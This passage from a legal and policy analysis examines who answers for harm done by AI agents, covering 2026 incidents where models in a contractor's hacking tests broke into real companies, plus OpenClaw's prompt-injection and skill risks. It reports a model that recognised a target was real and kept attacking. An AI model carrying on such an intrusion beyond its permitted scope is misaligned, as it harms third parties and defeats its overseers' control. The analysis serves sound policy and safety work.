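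The rules can also change without any public process. In 2025 Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* limited its high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses and excluded dealings between businesses. The 2026 version drops that limit and covers an employer's internal ranking of applicants, but Anthropic could relax the rules again on 30 days' notice. Customers sometimes have more influence through the press than through negotiation. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that on 18 November OpenAI revised the terms of a new service for businesses within hours of a reporter's questions about the legal claims customers had to give up.

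Normally, only the supplier and the builder can enforce their contract. If a builder lets its agent reject job applicants without the review that Anthropic requires, a rejected applicant cannot sue for breach of the usage policy, and a regulator cannot fine the builder for that breach. Anthropic can enforce the policy, but if the builder disputed its decision, the two companies would usually go to private arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin. The arbitrator's view of what counts as meaningful review would not bind anyone else, and other builders would probably never hear of it.

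## Test contractors whose agents broke into real companies

Developers pay the security company Irregular to find out what an attacker could do with their models, whereas most companies that run agents pay a developer for the model. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during Irregular's tests. Attacks by unsupervised models are one of the harms SB 53 is meant to address, but it probably did not require Irregular or any of the developers to report the break-ins.

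### What happened in the tests

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular built the practice environment. Anthropic and OpenAI both say the instructions stated that their models had no internet access, but the models did have access.

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a separate test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own past test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude entered the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April, and all of them involved Irregular's environment.

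In four of the runs, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company whose network it then entered. In the remaining run it scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one.

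The three Claude models involved reacted differently to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but carried on in all four runs. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from these differences because the comparisons were not controlled.

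The other developers learned of their cases from Irregular in late July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. The model was Muse Spark, and The Information reported that it had made changes inside the other company's system (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, after a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*).

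| Developer | Public disclosure in 2026 | Organisations entered | How it described the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular over internet access |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | One | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" |
| Google | September | Three | Unintended internet access |

The organisations in the table add up to eight, but some are probably counted more than once. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which Irregular published in August, says that several customers' models attacked the same real website. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for a scenario about a malicious employee and didn't notice that it matched a real web address. If all four developers' models entered that site, the total falls to about five.

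Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations, and hacking tests fill the logs with suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong. All of this helps explain why nobody noticed the incidents for so long.

#### Who accepted responsibility

Meta blamed Irregular's configuration. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but also said both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the choice of name and said the internet access was unintentional. The Record points out that Irregular's account covers only the name clash, not the other two incidents Anthropic described.

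Google said it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini stopped on its own in all three cases, and Google made sure the companies knew. But Gemini stopped only after entering their systems, so the checks did not prevent the intrusions.

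Irregular built the environment and seems to bear most of the blame for it. Anthropic also contributed, because its prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden text, and its monitoring missed the earliest attacks for about three months. The two companies effectively shared the deployer's role. Irregular supplied the network, Anthropic supplied the model and prompt, and each relied on a wrong assumption about the connection between them.

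### SB 53 and the contractor

Assuming Irregular has never trained a model above the threshold, it is not a frontier developer and had no duty to publish a framework or report an incident. The act mentions outside evaluators only where it requires developers to describe them in their own documents, and it sets no standard for how an evaluator should contain a model.

The act's whistleblower protections also cover only certain employees of frontier developers. An engineer at Irregular who wanted to warn the state about a dangerous test would have to rely on general employment law.

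Giving Irregular access to the models did not require the developers to publish a transparency report, because it did not count as deployment. The definition of "deploy" in AGORA's copy of the act excludes making a model available to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. This exclusion is sensible, because a developer can't publish the results of a test before the test has taken place.

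The exclusion leaves some doubt about the developer's other duties while a contractor has the model. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, but the act does not define internal use. A developer could argue that a test on someone else's network is not internal, and a regulator could reply that the developer ordered the test and uses the results. The regulator's reading seems better where the developer also writes the prompts and collects the transcripts, as Anthropic did.

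### Why the developers probably had nothing to report

The duty to report incidents applies whether or not the model has been deployed. The codified text on CounselStack covers "any critical safety incident pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". An incident in a contractor's test is therefore reportable if it fits one of the act's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

Loss of control and interference with a model's weights both count only if someone is hurt, and none of the companies reported an injury. That requirement applies even when a model attacks a company nobody meant it to attack, which could reasonably be called a loss of control. Anthropic also says that Claude did not copy itself out of the test.

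The break-ins come closer to a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They were arguably cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, since nobody who could have stopped them was watching, but the losses were far below the act's $1 billion threshold. Even if eight organisations had each lost $5 million, which nobody has suggested, the total would be $40 million, or 4% of the threshold.

The remaining question is whether the models deceived the developer. Irregular's scenario required them to try to avoid detection by the fictional company, not by the developer. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment, and Google has not described one.

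If a model had deceived Anthropic by hiding a real intrusion during the same exercise, Anthropic might have had to report it. The exception for tests designed to elicit such deception would probably not have applied, because Irregular designed the tests to measure hacking.

On the published facts, no report was due. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that none was due for OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, told Pho that this was a mistake.

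A duty to report would have alerted the state earlier. Google learned in late July about intrusions that had happened in May, so a 15-day deadline would have expired in August, about a month before the press revealed them. The public might still have learned nothing, because people cannot obtain these incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). California's Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of such reports in 2027.

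In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the act to require monitoring of models during training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording fits these break-ins much better than the current definitions do. If the requirement fell on developers, as the rest of the act does, they would presumably have to contract with evaluators such as Irregular to do the monitoring.

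### Computer-crime law and the problem of intent

A person who knowingly did what some of these models did could face criminal charges. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It has separate offences for causing damage, one of which applies even if the intruder neither intended nor foresaw the damage, as long as the access was intentional.

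California's computer-access statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, generally requires a person to act knowingly and without permission. Unlike the federal act, it also covers someone who knowingly causes another person's computer to be accessed, which could include a company that sends an agent to access it. The computer's owner can sue for damage or loss under section 502 without meeting the federal act's usual $5,000 minimum.

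Both statutes fit an unplanned intrusion badly. Irregular and the developers intended the models to attack simulated computers and thought the models could reach nothing else. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), by contrast, a graduate student named Robert Morris had released a self-copying program that crashed computers around the United States. He had not meant to cause the damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. According to the published accounts, nobody at Irregular or its customers had a comparable intention.

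A prosecutor might instead look for knowledge in the model. Opus 4.7's reasoning shows that it recognised the company was real before it continued the attack. If an employee had written the same words, they would be strong evidence against her, and a court might attribute her knowledge to her employer. But a model is not a legal person, and it is unsettled whether a company "knows" something recorded only in its agent's log.

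The prosecutor could argue that a company should not escape liability by giving an employee's job to software. The company could answer that a crime generally requires a guilty state of mind, and that none of its people had one. The company's argument seems stronger in a criminal case, at least if nobody read the log until the attack was over.

A second incident might be different, because American courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. Ordinary carelessness would still not be enough, but an evaluator that has read about these break-ins, suspects that its own network is open and decides not to check would be in a much worse position than Irregular was in May.

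#### What the victims could claim

A victim that sues under the federal act faces the same problem of intent. The act also rules out claims for the negligent design of software, so the victim could not simply argue that Anthropic should have built a more cautious model.

A negligence claim under state law does not require intent. The victim would have to show that Irregular or the developer failed to take reasonable care and caused the loss. Anthropic's account would help the victim because it lists precautions both companies could have taken, including monitoring the logs in real time.

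The claim could still fail for other reasons. California courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by negligence, and much of a victim's loss may be staff time spent investigating the intrusion. The developer could argue that Irregular, as an independent contractor, was responsible for its own mistakes. Courts make exceptions for some unusually dangerous work, which might include testing a hacking model with its safeguards off. A court could also reduce the award if the victim had been careless, and Irregular has said that the website in its scenario "lacked several common security practices".

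### The lawsuit against OpenAI

The main court case about a test of this kind is against a developer, OpenAI. In late September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other parties' systems without permission and order changes in how the company develops its models.

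LASST did not own the computers that the agents entered, so it could not easily sue directly under section 502, California's anti-hacking law. Instead, it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that OpenAI broke section 502 (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). A private party can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the unfair practice cost it money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so LASST has a reasonable chance of meeting this requirement.

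Intent may be harder to prove. LASST alleges that OpenAI deliberately switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking and then failed to supervise the agents properly. If true, this would show that OpenAI deliberately ran a risky test, but it would not prove that OpenAI intended or knew about the entry into Hugging Face. LASST could still succeed without proving a violation of section 502, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that are unfair but not illegal.

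OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The case appears to be pending, and a trial court's decision would not bind other courts. Hugging Face has not joined the suit.

On 12 November, other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit to stop them from developing more advanced models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists only developers as defendants. Suing developers makes sense for groups that want to change how the whole industry works, but it means neither case is likely to decide what a test contractor owes the companies its agents attack.

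### The British enquiries

In August, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, was only monitoring the incidents, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*. In October the ICO said it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. It did not name Google or Irregular.

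AISI had also reported an incident. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a cyber test. Unlike Irregular, AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose, so they could work as real attackers do. It had also disabled some safety filters. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 events, two of which involved an OpenAI model.

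Data protection law can apply to an evaluator because the law's duties depend on who processes personal data and why, not on who trained the model. In one respect, it also requires a less culpable state of mind than the American hacking laws. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to obtain personal data "knowingly or recklessly" without the consent of the organisation that controls the data. An evaluator that knew of a serious risk and unreasonably ignored it could therefore be guilty without intending an intrusion.

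These rules help only if an agent obtains personal data and British law applies to whoever ran it. Anthropic has not said whether the database Claude reached contained personal data, or where the company that owned it was based. The ICO's enquiries are not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### How far the lesson extends to other deployers

Test contractors tell agents to break into systems, which a property firm or a bank would normally never do. They also often run models without the usual safeguards, to measure what the models can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what Claude did. Irregular's figure of one in 10,000 therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary office agent will attack a third party.

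Contractors also work more closely with developers than most customers do. Anthropic had the transcripts of Irregular's tests and could search them once it knew what to look for. A developer may have no transcripts for a customer that uses its model through a cloud service or has negotiated zero data retention.

The failure of the controls is more relevant to ordinary deployers. Both companies relied on a sentence in a prompt to describe the test's limits, while the network allowed much more. A utility makes the same kind of mistake if it tells its agent never to touch a certain switch but gives it an account that can operate it. Irregular specialises in AI security and still missed the problem for months, so a firm without that expertise may do no better.

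One supplier's error can also affect more than one customer. Irregular reused a scenario with a faulty name for several customers, and their models attacked the same website. A builder that sells one agent to thousands of firms could repeat a bad permission setting on a much larger scale.

Outsiders depended on the companies to look for intrusions and tell them. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found it by searching old records, and searched only because OpenAI had disclosed its own failure a few days earlier.

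OpenAI says it will review how it agrees the scope of a test with evaluators, when a test must stop and how quickly an evaluator must report an incident. Anthropic plans stricter checks on its vendors. A developer can insist on such terms because it pays the contractor, but it has less reason to impose them on a builder that pays to use its model.

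## An open-source agent with no vendor behind it

OpenClaw is a free personal agent that does chores such as answering email, dealing with insurers and checking in for flights. Anyone can download it, read and change its code, and connect it to a model of their choice. Someone who runs it may have no contract with anybody, unlike Irregular, which worked under contract with the developers whose models it tested.

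### Who maintains it and what it can reach

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the agent in November 2025. By February, more than 100,000 users had starred (bookmarked) it on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI*. That month he took a job at OpenAI. He wrote in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that building a large company around the agent did not excite him and that a foundation would take it over.

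No company sells OpenClaw, but it has far more money and help than a hobby project. The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit with paid staff, keeps the software under the permissive MIT licence. The project names OpenAI and the University of Michigan among its major donors and says Tencent supplies full-time maintainers. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions and also leads a team inside OpenAI that works on improving the agent.

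Nobody has published a reliable count of its users. The project claimed more than three million in April, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). The foundation later claimed 4.5 million "new claws" every week but didn't define "claw". That weekly figure is higher than the total number of users claimed in April, so it probably counts installations or separate agents rather than people.

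According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run any command on the computer, read and change files, use the network, and send messages through any accounts the user has connected. When one person runs it, the default settings let it execute commands without asking. Everyone who can message the agent shares its authority, so if a user lets all her WhatsApp contacts message it, an acquaintance could ask it for her tax return.

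The project's documentation tells users to assume that somebody can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance. The project closes most reports of prompt injection (instructions hidden in an email or web page that the agent obeys) without action, unless the attack gets past a login, a policy setting or a sandbox.

OpenClaw supports dozens of model suppliers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It also works with Ollama and LM Studio, programs that run a downloaded model on the user's computer.

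### Reported security failures

The most systematic evidence comes from users' complaints. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) searched more than 25,000 posts in 13 Reddit forums about OpenClaw and found 162 about security. It also reviewed 358 GitHub issues tagged as security matters and kept the 180 that described a concrete problem. It matched the problems to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and counted 521 instances of 59 types. Most involved poor access control, exposed data, injected instructions or unsafe execution of commands.

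These figures count reported concerns and do not show what share of installations failed. But the researchers found that the agent repeatedly trusted messages, files or tools it should not have, at many stages of its work, so fixing individual bugs would not solve the problem.

Another measure is how many copies strangers can reach over the internet. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports of more than 500,000 such installations. Over 30,000 of them had material security risks, and attackers could use known flaws to run their own commands on over 15,000, about 3% of the total. These numbers are second-hand and date from the first half of 2026, and one person may run several installations.

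OpenClaw also lets users share "skills", which are tools with instructions for using them. Anyone with a GitHub account can upload one, and an agent can add skills to itself, as *VeriGrey* (2026) points out. A user could therefore run a stranger's code without having chosen it.

### What the foundation owes

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, they involve a practice banned by Article 5, or they fall under the transparency rules in Article 50.

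The last exception matters for OpenClaw because it writes to people. State Secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to the Dutch parliament that the disclosure duty covers providers of assistants that send emails or post online by themselves, but did not say who the provider is when the software is free. The foundation could argue that it supplies only scaffolding, that the user completes the system by adding a model, and that it does not act commercially. A regulator could reply that software designed to send email through a language model is an AI system no matter who supplies the model. That seems right, but the foundation's non-profit status leaves real doubt about whether it places anything on the market. Even if the duty applied to the foundation, it would require disclosure, which would not stop an agent from deleting files.

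The Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover open-source software that its maker does not monetise. Donations from companies do not by themselves make a project commercial, and a non-profit normally does not have a manufacturer's duties if it spends its surplus on its non-profit aims. The Act sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", bodies like the OpenClaw Foundation that give sustained support to free software others use commercially.

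A steward must have a documented policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities, cooperate with the authorities, and report actively exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps develop. These duties appear to start on 11 December 2027, because the article that creates them applies from that date. Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaching these duties.

A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw has the full duties of a manufacturer. Microsoft, for example, has announced an agent called Scout that uses OpenClaw's code. Those duties do not protect a person who downloads the free version of OpenClaw.

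### A private person using a supplier's model

Suppose a teacher in Rotterdam installs OpenClaw at home, connects it to Claude, and lets it sort her email and book her holidays. The AI Act places no duties on her, because it exempts individuals who use an AI system for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The exemption ends when she uses the agent for work. Aerdts's examples of high-risk uses include an assistant that assesses pupils, so if the teacher had the agent grade essays, the high-risk duties would apply from December 2027.

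The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar exemption for purely personal or household activity, which covers the teacher even though her inbox contains other people's data. But in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman who described her colleagues on a public website had gone beyond household activity. If the agent published the neighbours' complaints on an open web page, the teacher would probably lose the exemption, though she could argue that she never decided to publish them.

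Anthropic must comply with data protection law for the messages it processes, and with the AI Act's rules for model providers. SB 53 applies to it as the developer of a frontier model, but not to the foundation or the teacher. The teacher could report a critical safety incident through the state's public channel, but according to AGORA's copy of the act, the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only reports from developers.

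She has also accepted Anthropic's terms, which let the company block requests or close her account. Those terms are the only rules in this set-up that restrict what she does with the agent.

### The same person with a downloaded model

Suppose the teacher replaces Claude with an open-weight model that runs on her own computer. NVIDIA gives instructions for running OpenClaw on Qwen3.6-27B and recommends at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which high-end gaming computers have on their graphics cards.

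SB 53 almost certainly does not cover a model of that size. Its developer would need about 617 trillion training tokens, 40 times the number reported for Kimi K2, to reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. This estimate uses the same rule of thumb as for Cursor's Composer, six operations per parameter per training token. Even if an open-weight model exceeded the threshold, its developer could not see or stop the teacher's copy.

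The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, and this model would reach it if trained on about 62 trillion tokens. The provider of a model released under a free and open-source licence needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data if the model is below the threshold. Once the model passes it, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks despite the open licence.

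No supplier receives her data, so nobody has the GDPR duties that Anthropic had in the first set-up. The household exemption still covers her. Nor can a supplier suspend her access, and a developer whose licence restricts some uses would have to find her and sue to enforce those restrictions.

**In this set-up, nobody who makes, supplies or runs the agent has a legal duty to prevent it from harming others,** provided the model is below both thresholds and she keeps to personal use. From December 2027 the foundation will probably need its security policy, which covers flaws in the software, not what she asks the agent to do. She would have no preventive duty in California either, because the state's main privacy act applies to businesses. Potential victims, such as hospitals under NIS2, may still have a legal duty to protect themselves.

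She could also use an open-weight model that a hosting company runs for her. The host would then have data protection duties and could set its own terms, so the set-up would be closer to the one with Claude.

### A small firm using it for customer work

If a letting agency with three employees installs OpenClaw to answer tenants' messages, the personal exemptions no longer apply. Under the GDPR, the agency must secure tenants' data in proportion to the risk, have a suitable contract with any supplier that processes the data for it, and normally report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours. It may also need a formal risk assessment before it starts.

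OpenClaw's design makes the security duty hard to meet. According to its documentation, the project does not support sharing one agent among people who don't trust each other. Tenants who can message the agent would share its authority over the agency's files. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can also read the conversations of every other agent on the same installation. A data protection authority could use the project's documentation as evidence that the agency had been careless.

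Nannini and colleagues list Article 50 of the AI Act and the GDPR as the main rules for customer-service agents. The Act's open-source exclusion doesn't cover an agent that chats with tenants, because it has an exception for systems that fall under Article 50. If the agency customises the agent and runs it under its own name, it may count as the provider, which has to tell tenants they are talking to an AI. Otherwise it mainly has to give its staff some training, unless it uses the agent for something on the high-risk list, such as choosing whom to hire.

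The Cyber Resilience Act and SB 53 place no duties on the agency for using the agent. If it runs the agent on Claude, Anthropic's rules on human review also apply, which cover housing among other areas. Those rules don't apply if it uses a downloaded model, but the GDPR applies either way. The Sacramento property firm would have fewer legal duties, because California's privacy act generally applies only to businesses that have more than about $26.6 million in revenue or trade in large amounts of personal data. An older state law still requires reasonable security for certain kinds of personal information.

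| Rule | Private person, supplier's model | Private person, downloaded model | Small firm, customer work | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties on the user | None | None | Staff training; disclosure if the firm is the provider; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 for listed uses | Purely personal use |
| AI Act, duties on the model's provider | Apply | Copyright policy and training summary; more above the systemic-risk threshold | Depends on the model | No control over downloaded copies |
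| Cyber Resilience Act | Foundation's steward duties, apparently from 11 December 2027 | Same | Same; full duties if the firm sells its own version | Software that its maker does not monetise; mere users |
| SB 53 | Model's developer | Usually nobody | Model's developer, if the model is covered | 10^26 operations |
| Data protection law (EU) | Supplier | Nobody | Firm, and any supplier | Personal or household activity |
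| Supplier's terms | Bind the user | None, apart from any licence conditions | Bind the firm if it uses a hosted model | A model on the user's own machine |

### What governments and suppliers did

China took the strongest government action. In March 2026, notices warned state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Several had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that for some employees the ban extended to personal phones on the company's network.

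Sellers on Chinese resale platforms began offering a service to uninstall the agent, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026), so some private users were evidently worried. But the notices covered state workplaces, and adoption was surging elsewhere in the country when they were issued, as Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* notes. No published figure shows how many people stopped using the agent.

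The Dutch data protection authority warned against OpenClaw and similar agents on 12 February, citing data breaches and account takeovers, according to PPC Land. In April, Aerdts urged people to be very restrained in using OpenClaw and to keep it off systems that hold confidential data. Both statements were advice, so the teacher could lawfully ignore them.

Model suppliers acted mainly over money and computing capacity. Many users had connected OpenClaw to flat-rate subscriptions priced for human use, and an agent can send thousands of requests where a person sends dozens. In February Anthropic changed its consumer terms to ban such connections, according to Tech Digest. Google suspended paying users the same month, citing "malicious usage" and a decline in service, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026). Some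 users lost access to their wider Google accounts. Google later promised clear steps for restoring accounts but kept the ban, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

On 4 April, Anthropic stopped Claude subscriptions from covering use through OpenClaw, which raised some users' costs up to 50-fold, according to The Next Web (2026). In May, it partly reversed the change by giving subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside tools (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026).

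Anthropic's limits did not make the agents safer, because a user who paid the higher price could run the same agent with the same permissions. Users who refused to pay had a reason to switch to a model that Anthropic's terms did not cover. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) offered people cut off by Anthropic two ways to switch to open models, one of them fully local. The limits may have moved some people from the first set-up into the one with no preventive duties, though nobody has published a count.

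### After the agent has done harm

General law still applies once somebody is hurt. If the teacher tells her agent to break into a colleague's account, she commits a crime just as if she had done it herself. If the agent breaks in while carrying out a harmless task, a prosecutor faces the same problem of intent as with Irregular's tests.

A victim could sue her for negligence instead. The victim would argue that a careful person does not give an agent unlimited command access and an open inbox after the project has warned that strangers can trick it. She could answer that she used the default settings and that no ordinary user would have foreseen the result. Her answer would be weaker if she had read the warnings or the agent had misbehaved before.

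Suing the foundation would be harder. The MIT licence disclaims liability, though an outsider has not agreed to it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not require proof of fault and covers products sold after 9 December 2026, but it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The victim would also have to trace the attack to the teacher, whose computer may hold the only record of what the agent did.

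### Do such users have too little money and access to matter?

A defender of the current laws could reply that a private person with one computer is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Frontier laws focus on a few rich companies because their models could do the most damage, and regulating millions of households would cost a great deal and achieve little. This is right for most users. An agent with access to one inbox and one bank account can cause its owner serious trouble but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a model small enough to run on a home computer is usually less capable than the best hosted ones.

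The reply is weaker where many agents share the same flaw. If an attacker took over the 15,000 installations with known flaws in a single incident, losses would have to average about $67,000 each to reach SB 53's threshold of $1 billion, which is implausible for home users. If a flaw affected all 500,000 reachable installations, the average would only have to be $2,000. Criminals already hijack large numbers of ordinary computers without AI, but an agent also has working access to its owner's accounts and permission to act in her name.

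An agent's access also has little to do with its user's wealth. A network engineer with modest savings may have the passwords to a hospital's systems on the laptop where she runs OpenClaw, and an agent that found them could get into those systems. The Chinese notices that covered personal phones on company networks seem to reflect this risk. The hospital has its own duty to secure its systems, but it may not know about the agent.

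## Proposals to put duties on builders and deployers

General negligence law requires anyone who runs an agent to take reasonable care, but few rules aimed at large-scale harm apply to home users or to companies that build agents on rented models. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed several ways to change this, though most of the bills would still put their heaviest duties on the companies that train the models.

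### Three options for modified models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the fullest account of the choices. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's foundation model "via fine-tuning, scaffolding, or other techniques". That includes the software company behind the Sacramento repair agent, even though it never retrained the model. The property firm falls outside the definition because it uses the model as it is. The paper therefore covers most application builders but few agent deployers.

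Downstream developers can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, even if they intend no harm. Williams and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, and others in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards by accident. These experiments show how a rule that binds only the original developer can fail once somebody else changes the model, although the models are old and the results do not show how well today's safeguards would survive.

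The first option is to regulate downstream developers directly. They might have to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and report risks and incidents. One rule for all of them would be unlikely to work because they range from individuals to large corporations. Williams and colleagues would use criteria to select a few for regulation, ideally those likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

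A regulator can't measure that directly, so it would need a test based on something easier to observe. According to the study, modifications may be more dangerous when the original model is highly capable or its weights are public, and a law could use either fact as a test. The European Commission's later test, based on whether a modification used more than a third of the original computation, would not work for agents because scaffolding needs almost no training. A builder could write an excellent harness for breaking into networks and stay far below that threshold.

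One of the study's comparisons is with aviation, where a company that makes a major change to an aircraft's design needs approval even if another company built the aircraft. The comparison supports the principle that whoever changes a dangerous product should answer for the change. It is less useful as a model for the approval procedure, because aircraft designs change slowly, while a builder may change an agent every week.

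Under the second option, the law would make the original developer reduce the risk from modifications, for example by adding safeguards or limiting what customers can change. This would keep the law focused on a few well-resourced companies. If the developer's measures failed, though, the regulator might have no power over the company that made the modification. Developers might also restrict too much; for example, a developer that feared a large penalty could refuse to serve any company that tests network security, including the careful ones.

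The third option is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, applies to downstream developers, without adding new regulation. Existing American law already provides some basis for liability. Dickinson Wright points to *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against the company that supplied the hiring software, on the theory that it acted as the employer's agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a deployer would struggle to shift the blame to its software. But victims can use these rules only after the damage is done, and a small builder could not pay for a catastrophe.

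Williams and colleagues recommend parts of all three. They want voluntary guidance for both groups, and they want any law on the original developers to require them to reduce the risk from modifications. They also say governments should monitor downstream developers and be ready to regulate those that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The study covers the EU and Britain, but its advice would suit the United States too.

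The weak point of waiting for evidence before regulating builders is monitoring. A government needs some way to get that evidence, and builders mostly don't have to register their agents or report what goes wrong.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act is the American bill that would do most to bind deployers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents. It would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

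The bill would hold operators and developers to different standards, MeriTalk reports. It would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an operator that knowingly runs an agent which "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

The operator standard makes more sense if the user, rather than the agent, must be reckless. Read literally, the phrase describes the agent, but recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, and software has no state of mind in law. Hawley himself wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

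The change would remove much of the difficulty prosecutors have in proving intent when an agent breaks in unprompted. The federal act now punishes reckless damage only if it follows an intentional break-in, and the penalty is up to five years in prison in serious cases. Under the bill, deliberately running the agent would in effect take the place of intending to break in.

Developers would face the harsher standard, "reason to know," which covers a company that should have noticed a danger and did not. This is close to ordinary negligence, a common basis for a lawsuit but an unusual one for a serious crime, and a defendant would probably challenge it. A clear advantage of the wording is that a developer could not protect itself by declining to test its agent.

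#### Penalties and lawsuits

Hawley says his plan would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy says the heads of large AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". An executive who personally approved a reckless test would be easier to convict than one who knew nothing about it.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. Some states would probably use the power. Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants the court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, according to Dickinson Wright.

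Victims might gain less. If Congress put the new offences in the same section of the federal act, victims' existing right to sue would presumably cover them. But the act also bars claims for negligent software design, and that bar might block suits under the developer standard. Unless Congress changed that clause too, a hospital might be able to sue a reckless operator but not the company that designed the agent.

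#### A careless deployer and a careful one

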